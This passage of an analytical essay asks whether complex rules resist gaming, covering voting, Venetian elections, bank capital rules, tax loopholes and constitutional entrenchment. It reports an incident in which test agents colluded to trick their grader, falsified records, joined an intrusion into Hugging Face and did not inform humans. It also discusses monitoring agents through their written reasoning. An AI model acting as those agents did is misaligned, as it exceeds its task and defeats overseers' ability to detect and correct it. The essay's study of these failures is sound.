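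Process is also harder to check when the drafter is a very capable AI. The judges understood the whitefish producers' complaint, so they could see that the agency had ignored it. But such an AI could write a persuasive answer to every comment, whether or not the answers had anything to do with its decision. Caputo hopes that examining a model's internal workings, and reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, could give people a better guarantee than they get from human officials. An incident in the summer of 2026 provides some evidence on this, and more evidence on whether AI systems will guard one another.

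### Seven hundred agents and no informer

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on a large number of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can and will do.

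Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible through an oversight, and they worked together on ways to trick the program they believed would mark them. About 700 later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to find out how the marking worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the intrusion and says the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

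Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the intrusion was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been using the shared channel for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. METR reports one agent that refused outright. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that did.

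Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, took the incident as a test of the common reply that people will have plenty of AI on their side against a rogue system, and thought the idea "came up short". The incident does count against one version of that idea, because it shows that agents like these don't of their own accord become what Hurwicz called intervenors, even when they recognise that something is wrong.

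It tells us less about a circle of guards, because OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch each other. METR also mentions no reward for reporting. A few of the agents that thought of reporting saw no easy way to do it, and others thought it wasn't their job. Some took their concerns to the shared channel instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

Still, the silence is striking. If each of the 700 had had even a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, independently of the rest, the chance that none of them would do so was

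0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. So either the chance for each agent was far below 1 per cent, or the agents' decisions were not independent. Both are plausible. The agents were running on only a few models, one of which did most of the work, so they were much closer to the brothers in the circle than to 700 strangers.

The agents were able to restrain one another. They developed conventions for pausing work and vetoing each other's plans, and began signing messages to prevent impersonation. In one case an agent asked permission to email a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed the request as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But these controls mostly served the group's own projects, much as the members of Myerson's ruling faction protect one another and not the people outside it.

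The agents' written reasoning was very informative, which bears on Caputo's hope. Investigators could read agents admitting that they were exceeding their instructions. Many of the same agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained some falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and METR wasn't sure why. They may not have expected the marking program to look at it. If so, agents that know someone is reading may not be as frank.

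METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They called those agents "often-unreliable", so the search could have missed a report to a human. METR was, in a sense, using AI to check AI, and its investigators didn't think they could leave the agents unsupervised.

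### Rules for institutions made of agents

Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) begins with the same incident. He argues that making each agent well behaved isn't enough, because the same agents can produce very different results under different rules. He derives seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with a scientific journal in which AI agents write and review the papers.

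| Principle | In the journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Agents' operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews, or reviewers who collude |
| Authority must be open to challenge | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Editors learn to please whoever measures them |
| Separate jobs that need different judgement | One decision on whether a paper is sound, another on how much attention it deserves | The parts may stop working together |
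| Keep judgements independent | Reviewers come from different operators and models, and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Agents that look independent may share the same errors |
| Reward criticism and correction | A published paper stays open to challenge | Pointless or tactical challenges |
| Humans set the goals | People choose the research priorities, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever earns the reward |
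| Revise the rules as agents adapt | Researchers compare different sets of rules | Openness helps agents collude as well as helping people check them |

An agent can also be copied or replaced, so punishing it may achieve nothing. Törnberg therefore wants to hold accountable the people or organisations that run the agents, and to keep records of what each agent did and which model it used.

The incident supports some of these principles better than others. The first addresses free-riding, a familiar problem among humans, but METR saw hardly any of it among the agents. They shared what they found without being rewarded, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. The trouble came from too much cooperation, and a rule that rewards contribution would not have reduced it.

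Independence seems more important. If the guards in the thief example were all copies of one AI model, and no copy would ever inform on another, adding more copies would achieve nothing. But a single guard from a different maker, with a 25 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the plot, would raise each conspirator's expected fine from zero to 12.5 coins, which is more than the bribe. That guard would need a way to reach a human, which the agents in July either lacked or didn't look for. The owner would also have to keep it out of the other guards' conversation, since over 90 per cent of the established participants in July joined the attack.

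This is only arithmetic, and nobody knows whether models from different companies would behave so differently. Törnberg says that rules that work for people may not work for agents, and that his principles are hypotheses to test. He proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, and measuring what they achieve separately from whether they stay within their instructions. A group might achieve more while straying further from its instructions, as the agents in July did when they pooled their skills. Törnberg has built a journal called MoltJournal that puts five of the principles into practice. Because he also runs it, others will need to judge how well it works.

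Törnberg notes that such experiments could show whether agents pursue the objectives people give them, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. He leaves that decision to humans, who he says must answer to the people it affects. In a democracy those people include the voters, whom Hurwicz placed above all the other guardians.

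## Whether complicated rules are harder to game

Voters can game rules too, by filling in a ballot that misstates what they want. A voting method is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by doing this. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that no reasonable way of choosing among three or more candidates from ranked ballots is strategy-proof. Some theorists then looked for methods under which a lie that would help the voter exists but is too hard to find. Voting is one field where people have proposed complexity as a defence and then tested it.

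### Ballots that are hard to fake

Suppose five skippers are choosing a chair from Ann, Bea, Carl and Dina. They use the Borda count, which gives a candidate 3 points for each first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a fourth. Three skippers rank them Ann, Bea, Carl, Dina, and the other two rank them Bea, Ann, Carl, Dina. Ann wins 13 points to 12. But if one of Bea's supporters moves Ann to the bottom of his ballot, Bea wins 12 to 11.

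Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how much work it takes to find such a ballot when the voter already knows everyone else's. Under the Borda count it takes very little. The skipper puts Bea first, then fills each lower place in turn with anyone who can go there without stopping Bea from winning outright. Ann can't go second or third, so Carl and Dina take those places and Ann goes last. If no remaining candidate can go in the next place, no ballot will work. With 20 candidates he needs at most 190 of these checks, although there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to fill in the ballot.

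The same procedure works against several other well-known voting methods, and combining them doesn't prevent this. Bartholdi and colleagues describe a "baroque" score that adds a third of the Borda count to fixed fractions of two other scores. A dishonest voter can still quickly work out the best ballot under this score.

One voting method does resist manipulation, and chess federations use something close to it to break ties. Each candidate's score is the number of rivals she beats head to head, minus the number who beat her. If candidates tie, the winner is the one whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. The votes are easy to count, but it is hard to work out how to cheat, because moving a candidate up the ballot may earn him a win, which raises the tie-break score of everyone who beat him.

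Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding the right lie under this method is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a quick algorithm for one such problem would give a quick algorithm for them all. *Complexity of Voting* (Endriss, 2009) describes a 1991 follow-up that proved the same for the single transferable vote with one winner. In that system, the weakest candidate drops out each round and her votes pass to her supporters' next choices.

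Both of these methods take a couple of sentences to explain, while the complicated score is longer but still easy to cheat. These methods are hard to cheat because one choice affects many results at once. A drafter can add any number of clauses to a rule without creating that effect.

### Hard cases and typical ones

The proof concerns the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. There are only 720 ways to rank six candidates, and a laptop can try them all in an instant. Larger elections may usually be easy to work out too. In 2010 the computer scientist Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote on artificial and real elections. In almost every one, a computer could easily find a lie that would help a voter or show that there was none. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later proved that when voters' rankings are random, opportunities for a single voter to gain by lying become rare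 only slowly as elections grow. This holds for every method that isn't close to one nobody can manipulate, such as dictatorship.

All this work assumes a voter who has seen everyone else's ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested voters who had only something like a poll. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network chose a ballot based on one voter's opinion of the candidates and one of six kinds of partial information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or a table of who would beat whom. The researchers measured how much better the voter did on average than by voting honestly.

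Even small networks learned to cheat the Borda count. Instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, resisted cheating well, although a cheating voter who knew every ballot could gain considerably. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both elect any candidate who beats every other head to head, were the most resistant overall.

Another method, Nanson's, repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Finding a lie that helps the voter is NP-hard under this method when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to benefit from lying under two of the three assumptions tested about voters' preferences. Even the best networks failed under the third, where voters prefer candidates whose views are near their own, so the protection depended more on voters' preferences than on the hardness proof.

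Adding clauses to a voting rule didn't reliably make it harder to game. Black's method elects the candidate who beats all the others head to head, and uses the Borda count when there isn't one. It was still open to much of the gaming that affects Borda. Stable Voting adds a procedure to Split Cycle for choosing among several winners. It was barely open to gaming with 11 voters, but more open with 10, when two candidates can tie head to head.

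The effect of adding candidates is more relevant to a large capability gap. Going from three candidates to six increased what a perfectly informed cheat could gain, but the networks, which were more limited cheats, captured a smaller share of that gain. This is only one result from small committees with a single dishonest voter, but it suggests that complexity may protect people better from others of similar ability than from someone far more capable.

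### The election of the Doge

From 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the Doge, in ten rounds. The rounds began with the Great Council, which had about 480 eligible members in 1268.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 electors | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 electors | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 electors | – |
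| 5 | Vote | 25 electors | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 electors | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 electors | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 electors | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 electors | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The Doge | 25 of 41 |

No group of electors could include two members of the same family. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, thinks the aim was to stop one family or clique from installing its candidate and gaining permanent control. A briber couldn't know in advance which 41 men would make the final choice.

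Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated the chances of buying an election under the Venetian rules when two factions each back one candidate. Someone who buys 60 per cent of the voters is certain to win a simple majority vote, but their formula gives him about a 67 per cent chance under the Venetian rules. But the rules also help a smaller buyer. Someone who buys only 30 per cent would lose a majority vote, but wins about 19 per cent of the time under the Venetian rules.

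Mowbray and Gollmann then designed a simpler election with seven rounds. Lots repeatedly reduce the electors to nine, and seven of the nine must approve each member of the next group of 45. For factions of every size, the chance of winning was within a tenth of a percentage point of the chance under the original rules. If a faction of at least 43 men gets seven of the first nine places, it can control every later vote, whatever the remaining lots produce.

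Nearly all the protection against gaming therefore came from chance and the demand for large majorities, and most of the complexity was unnecessary. This matters for rules that have to withstand very capable people, because greater intelligence may help someone see through a complicated procedure but gives no advantage in a fair lottery.

The lottery still has to be fair. From 1328 the lots were drawn by the first boy a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and released him at the right moment. The voting rounds had weaknesses too. In 1423 Francesco Foscari went from 17 approvals in one ballot of the final group to 26 in the next, and won. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, to tempt others into backing Foscari, and then switched to him. At some point the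 Venetians began voting on all the candidates at once, which removes the reason for this trick.

The ceremony itself may have been useful as what Mowbray and Gollmann call "security theatre", by showing the oligarchs that everyone took the choice seriously and would obey the winner. The procedure did not spread power very widely, since the 75 Doges elected this way had only 44 surnames between them.

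Genoa's similarly elaborate system was less successful. Its constitution of 1528 divided the ruling class into 28 groups and gave them equal representation through rounds of voting, nomination and lot. Molinari, in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated the rounds using data on the nobility of the time and found the system heavily biased. A complicated procedure can hide a bias as well as prevent one, and it is hard to tell which from reading the rules.

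### The dog and the frisbee

Bank rules have grown much longer than any voting procedure, and the people subject to them have more money to spend on finding gaps. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners would lose before its lenders lost anything. Regulators want banks to have enough capital, and can check this with a simple measure or a detailed one. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by the value of everything the bank owns. The detailed one, the risk-weighted ratio, counts safer assets at less than their full value, so a bank with safe assets needs less capital.

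A bank's leverage ratio and its risk-weighted capital ratio can each show changes that the other does not. Suppose a bank has £4 billion of capital, £60 billion of mortgages and £20 billion of business loans. Its leverage ratio is 4/80, or 5 per cent. If mortgages count at half their value and business loans count in full, its risk-weighted assets are £50 billion and its risk-weighted ratio is 8 per cent. If the bank replaces its business loans with £40 billion of mortgages, borrowing the extra £20 billion, its leverage ratio falls to 4 per cent but its risk-weighted ratio stays at 8 per cent. If it instead replaces its original mortgages with an equal value of business loans, its leverage ratio stays at 5 per cent but its risk-weighted ratio falls to 5 per cent.

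The first international agreement on bank capital, reached in Basel in 1988, ran to 30 pages and had five risk weights. The second, in 2004, ran to 347 pages and let banks use their own models of risk. The third had reached 616 pages by 2010. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimated that a large bank now had to make several million calculations, compared with fewer than ten a generation earlier. They thought this gave banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage", or shifting business to wherever the rules demand least capital. The title refers to the simple rule dogs follow to catch frisbees, which is to run so that the frisbee stays at a constant angle to their eyes.

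Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England examined the capital that about 100 of the world's largest banks held before the financial crisis. Thirty-seven later failed or needed a government rescue. The risk-weighted capital ratios of the failed banks and the survivors did not differ significantly. The failed banks' leverage ratios were lower by 1.2 percentage points on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

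The result was reversed for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio helped predict which would fail, and the leverage ratio didn't. Haldane and Madouros suggested that detailed measures may work better for simpler banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. They also noted that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

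A further test used five standard indicators of a bank's health, including its capital and earnings. A model using all five fitted past failures well. But when estimated from random samples of 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks less accurately than any single indicator did. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of how much cash and similar assets a bank had. A model with many parts tends to fit accidents in its data as if they were patterns.

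This is a good argument against complicated rules, but it isn't about gaming. A rule could predict badly without anyone exploiting it, and one that predicts well may stop doing so once banks have a reason to manage the number. José De Gregorio, a former governor of Chile's central bank, made this point in his reply to the speech, *Comments on the Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). He thought leverage had predicted failures well mainly because regulators hadn't limited it. If they had, banks would have arranged their business to meet the limit, and some other measure would have predicted better. The American result fits this, because leverage was a target there and predicted poorly. Haldane and Madouros recognised the danger and recommended giving the two ratios more equal weight.

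De Gregorio also thought that gaming produces complexity. Legislators who fear blame for the next crisis try to cover every case, and lobbyists obtain exemptions that need careful definition. If so, a long rulebook may reflect how much people have already gamed it, and comparing long rulebooks with short ones will make length look worse than it is.

Later researchers tested both sides. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), David Aikman and colleagues at the Bank of England and elsewhere again found that simple indicators often predicted bank failures in the crisis better than complicated ones. In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017), Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang studied European banks before a leverage limit took effect. They found that the banks affected by the limit took somewhat more risk, as De Gregorio would expect, but that their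 extra capital more than offset it.

Banks also gamed the timing of the measurement. Many banks outside the United States reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), Benjamin Munyan found that non-American banks temporarily withdrew about $170 billion from one American lending market at the end of each quarter. The Basel committee later made the simple rule a little longer by requiring banks to disclose some daily averages too.

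The evidence on banks supports using a simple measure alongside a detailed one, since a bank then has to satisfy both. It doesn't show that simple rules are generally harder to game.

### AI systems that look for loopholes

Banks and rich taxpayers pay experts a great deal to find gaps in the rules. If AI systems could do this cheaply, the length of a law would deter fewer people from looking for them. The simulated workers who shifted income between tax years had to learn only a few tax brackets, whereas a real tax adviser has to read the law.

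In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested language models on 36 known American schemes for reducing tax. Most came from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each scheme took experts at least nine hours to write out and check. The researchers gave the models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the steps of the scheme, and asked whether it was viable, meaning that a taxpayer could make a reasonable legal case for it. They also sabotaged a version of each scheme by changing one step so that the scheme would certainly fail.

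| Model | Real schemes it called viable | Sabotaged schemes it called viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The high scores on real schemes mean little by themselves, because a model that approved everything would also get full marks. When asked the stricter question of whether a sabotaged scheme was legally correct, o3, Claude and Gemini rejected all 36. But the researchers had rewritten the sabotaged steps until the models did so, so that result isn't an independent test.

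Checking the false alarms would be expensive. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 schemes, of which ten work. If o3 judged them as it judged the schemes in the test, it would approve nearly all of the ten and about 330 of the rest, and a tax lawyer would have to find the ones that work. A wealthy client may not mind, because one working scheme can pay for a lot of checking.

The researchers also asked models to invent tax schemes, and none did so consistently well. But an older model, o1-preview, produced one that worked and appeared to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues believe this was the first time a language model had invented a tax strategy. They hope governments will use such models to close loopholes before anyone exploits them.

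Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested whether models could find flaws without knowing where to look. Lawyers took real legislation and made small changes that looked harmless but broke it, for instance by narrowing a definition so that conduct the law had banned became legal. The models received both versions and had to explain what was wrong. Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10 per cent, and o4-mini lowest, at 1.85 per cent, but the margins of error were wide, so the ranking means little. The lawyers had also shortened the laws to fit what the models could read, which probably made the task easier. On the other hand, each puzzle had only one accepted answer, while a real body of law may contain many flaws.

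Another approach gives less of the reasoning to the language model. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) translates legal text into a formal language so that a planning program can search it for profitable sequences of steps. This should produce fewer imaginary loopholes, but only if the translation is right. Blair-Stanek and colleagues warn that translating even a few sections of tax law takes a lot of effort.

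These tests used models that their makers have since replaced with stronger ones, so newer models may score higher. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept looking for ways around a marking program. But a marking program gives an agent feedback as soon as it tries something, while a tax authority may take years to object.

### Finding loopholes and closing them

How much harm a loophole does depends on how long it stays open. If people find λ loopholes a year and the authorities take T years to close each one, the number open at any time settles at

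λ × T.

As an illustration, if people find 4 loopholes a year and each takes 3 years to close, 12 are open at any time. If AI systems raise discoveries to 40 a year and closing still takes 3 years, 120 are open. To get back to 12, the authorities would have to close each loophole in under four months.

Laws often take longer than that to repair. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members, including the deputy prime minister, turned out to hold a second citizenship, some without knowing it. Sadler and Sherburn count about 18 months of disruption before by-elections and court rulings resolved the matter. The clause is short, but the trouble came from its interaction with other countries' citizenship laws, which no Australian drafter controls.

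Repairs can also create loopholes, as they did when British officials changed how they measured small fishing boats. If each repair creates r new loopholes on average, and people eventually find them, the number open becomes

λ × T / (1 − r).

If people discover 4 original loopholes a year and each loophole takes 3 years to close, 12 are open at a time when repairs create no new ones, and 24 are open when each repair creates half a new one on average (r = 1/2). If every repair creates at least one, the total keeps growing. Complexity probably matters most in making repairs create new loopholes, because a drafter who changes one definition in a law with many connected parts may not notice everything that depends on it.

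In the model, there are always more loopholes to find. Suppose instead that a law contains 100 and fixing them creates no new ones. If people find 4 a year, they take 25 years to find them all, and no more than 12 are ever open at once. If they find 40 a year, they take two and a half years, and all 100 are open for the next six months. Each loophole is still open for three years after it is found, so the total is 300 loophole-years in both cases. Faster searching doesn't increase the total damage, but it concentrates the damage into a few years, which could be dangerous for a government that depends on the revenue.

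A government that searches a bill before passing it can do better, because no one can use a loophole that it removes from the draft. If it caught three quarters of the 40, only 10 a year would get into law, and 30 would be open at any time. Searching laws already in force helps less. The tax authority learns about a loophole sooner, but if the legislature takes three years to close it, anyone else who finds it can use it in the meantime.

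Rules that are slow to change give an advantage to whoever games them, even if the rules are as hard to overturn as Hanson and Grace hope.

### What would settle the question

The voting experiments tested the same cheats against different rules, which the bank and tax studies did not do. Someone could test the fishing quota in the same way. Lawyers would write a one-page version and a thirty-page version, both meant to limit the catch to 100 tonnes of cod. Under each version, skippers, fisheries lawyers and AI systems of different strengths would try to kill more than 100 tonnes in a simulated bay without breaking the rules, and would earn money for every extra tonne.

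If the longer version slowed all of them down, that would be some evidence that complexity is a defence. If it slowed the skippers but not the strongest AI systems, it would mainly protect people who could afford those systems from people who couldn't. The lawyers should then repair both versions and run the contest again, because the number of new loopholes each repair creates may matter more than the number at the start.

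The simulated bay would leave out lobbying and long court cases, so real records would help too. For each scheme on its list, the IRS could try to establish when advisers first sold it, when officials noticed it and when the law closed it. If officials noticed schemes sooner as AI improved, but the law still took as long to close them, the legislature would be the source of the delay.

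## Whom rules that are hard to change protect

When a rule is slow to fix, the delay helps people who exploit it, but it also helps anyone who likes the rule as it stands. The bay's ten skippers might, for example, need nine votes to change the quota. If the quota gives the two largest boats 30 tonnes each and the other eight 4 tonnes each, the owners of the large boats can block every reform and keep 60 of the 92 tonnes. If it gives every boat 10 tonnes, the same requirement stops eight skippers from taking the other two's shares. So whether the requirement protects the weak depends on how the quota divided the catch when it became hard to change.

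Constitutions have restricted amendments both to protect the slave trade and to protect human dignity. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 bars any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity.

### Tangled rules and locked rules

Entrenchment means deliberately making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Drafters usually do it by requiring a large majority, or a second vote after an election.

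Rules can also become hard to change without anyone planning it. Skippers borrow money against their quotas, builders design boats to fit them, and neighbouring countries sign treaties that assume them. Anyone who rewrites the quotas then has to deal with all three. In 1975 Gordon Tullock described a related problem, the "transitional gains trap". A skipper who bought her share last year at full price makes no special profit from the quota, but abolishing it would ruin her.

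If a rule is hard to change because loans and treaties depend on it, a more capable designer could trace them all and work out fair compensation, but her skill wouldn't win the votes to lift a two-thirds requirement. Those loans and treaties make the rule protect anyone who has arranged their affairs around it, including people who arrived long after it was written, whereas drafters can entrench a rule against particular opponents.

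### How long constitutions last

Most entrenched constitutions don't last long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) treat ambitious leaders as a principal threat to them and find that wars and other crises also destabilise them. Another version of the paper puts the mean lifespan since 1789 at only 17 years. According to the Cline Center's summary of their 2009 book on the subject, only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years.

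If the risk were the same every year, that would mean a constitution had about a 3.6 per cent chance of ending in any given year, and about one in 38 would last 100 years. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that 14 of about 900 have done so, or one in 64, a lower figure partly because many constitutions are still too young. Constitutions in democracies last longer, averaging 43 years, the legal scholar Richard Albert told Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*.

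Part of the difference comes from design. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) lists three features that help a constitution last: flexibility, detail and the inclusion of many groups. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton add that constitutions with judicial review and a fairly low threshold for amendment tend to last longer, because people who can't adjust a rigid constitution end up replacing it. Albert's example of extreme rigidity is the constitution that John Locke helped to write for Carolina in 1669. It was supposed to last for ever without amendment, but the colony's owners issued a revised version the next year.

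These are correlations, and peaceful countries may both choose flexible rules and keep their constitutions for other reasons. Survival also measures how long a constitution lasts, not how long it protects anybody. Norway's constitution of 1814, which scholars praise for its flexibility, barred Jews from the country. In 1842 most members of parliament voted to lift the ban, but they fell short of the required two-thirds, and it stayed until 1851. The threshold protected the drafters' prejudice from a majority, and the people kept out by the ban had no vote.

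### Rules or habits

Drafters may have less control over the pace of change than they think. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton compared many countries' amendment rules with how often those countries amended their constitutions. What they call amendment culture, a shared attitude to whether amending is desirable, predicted the number of amendments better than the rules did. Countries with higher voting thresholds even tended to have more amendments.

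Ginsburg and Melton had no surveys of these attitudes, so they used the amendment rate under each country's previous constitution. This is a weak measure, because countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution. If a country requires a two-thirds vote under both its old and new constitutions and rarely amends either, the cause could be habit or the two-thirds vote. Adding a past rate to a statistical model like this can also hide the effect of slow-changing factors such as amendment rules. Later researchers instead used surveys of trust and civic activism, and found only a weak link with amendment across countries.

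The comparison between countries therefore does not settle the question. It may also miss cases where a threshold matters greatly for a few years, as it did in Chile.

### Chile's constitution of 1980

After the armed forces seized power in Chile in 1973, the new government set up a commission to draft a constitution. One member was Jaime Guzmán, a conservative lawyer who, according to *Persona, Sociedad y Estado en Jaime Guzmán*, later founded and led the party UDI. In a 1979 essay, Guzmán wrote that if his opponents ever came to govern, the constitution should leave them so few options that they would have to act much as he would have wished. He compared the constitution to a playing field that limits what the players can do.

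Officially, 67 per cent of voters approved Chile's constitution in 1980, but the government held the vote without an electoral register and restricted the opposition's campaign. Under it, the president, the Supreme Court and a council that included the military commanders would appoint nine senators. Some chapters could be changed only if three-fifths of the members agreed in two successive Congresses.

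In 1988 the dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost a plebiscite on whether he should stay in power. His government and the opposition then agreed on 54 amendments, which more than 85 per cent of voters approved in 1989. These raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38 and replaced the double vote with a single two-thirds vote, but kept the appointed senators. The opposition seems to have miscalculated, because it expected to remove the remaining obstacles later with help from the more moderate of the two right-wing parties.

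The electoral law made this harder. Each district elected two members, and a list took both seats only if it won at least twice as many votes as the next list, so just over a third of the vote could win half the seats. In western Santiago in 1989, Guzmán became a senator with about 17 per cent of the vote. Ricardo Lagos, from the opposition, lost with about 31 per cent because his list won slightly less than twice as many votes as Guzmán's. Nationally, the opposition won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the nine appointed senators brought the total to 47 and left it without a majority.

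Left-wing gunmen murdered Guzmán in 1991, but the appointed senators remained until 2005. By then the entrenched rules had protected the right for fifteen years. They largely gave way once centre-left governments had gained some influence over the appointments. The senators were then less useful to the right, and the parties agreed to abolish their seats. Lagos, by now president, signed the amended constitution.

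The Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2018), which promotes Guzmán's ideas, defends the constitution by pointing out that its drafters came from several political traditions, that citizens took part in the reforms agreed before 1990, and that governments of different parties have since ruled under it. The foundation later credited Guzmán's influence on the constitution with guiding Chile through the most important period of development in its history (Fundación Jaime Guzmán, 2023).

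After mass protests in Chile in 2019, 78 per cent of voters chose to have a new constitution. An elected convention wrote the first draft. The right had too few seats in the convention for a veto, and about 62 per cent of voters rejected the draft in September 2022. An elected council with a right-wing majority wrote the second draft, which about 56 per cent rejected in December 2023.

Entrenchment can't explain these defeats, since a simple majority of voters could have passed either text. Turnout differed because voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in the two later votes, but many Chileans seem to have wanted to replace the constitution and been unable to agree on a replacement. Whoever writes the rules first gains from such disagreement even without a high threshold for change, because the old rules stay in force until opponents unite behind new ones.

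### A pledge that its author could rewrite

Other drafters keep the power to change a rule whenever they like. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed the company to pausing training temporarily if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

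The main reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger depends on what all AI developers do. If a careful company paused and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly, that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, and that Anthropic's own danger thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

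Anthropic says it will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It also kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Since its second version, the policy had said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

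The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise it, though he concedes that it was easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

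The two sides disagree less about the decision than about its consequences. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but that companies should be held accountable for breaking their promises. Mowshowitz also prefers abandoning a commitment openly to abandoning it silently, and expects people to trust the next one less. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges. They still think it is better to be honest about the constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

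The pledge was supposed to protect the public, who had no say in changing it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. By 26 May Anthropic had issued three more versions. Norway, by comparison, has to hold an election between the proposal of a constitutional amendment and the vote on it.

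Making the whole policy hard to change would also have locked in its vague thresholds. Anthropic could instead have stayed free to correct the tests while promising to give a year's notice, or get an outsider's consent, before weakening the duty to pause. Someone would then have to decide which changes corrected the tests and which weakened the duty, but that is easier than judging the whole policy.

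### Goals that an AI system could keep fixed

Guzmán's protections weakened as the people who ran Chile's institutions changed and his allies found new interests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove causes of change like these. They claim that an institution without these causes of change would be feasible, but do not say that anyone is likely to build one.

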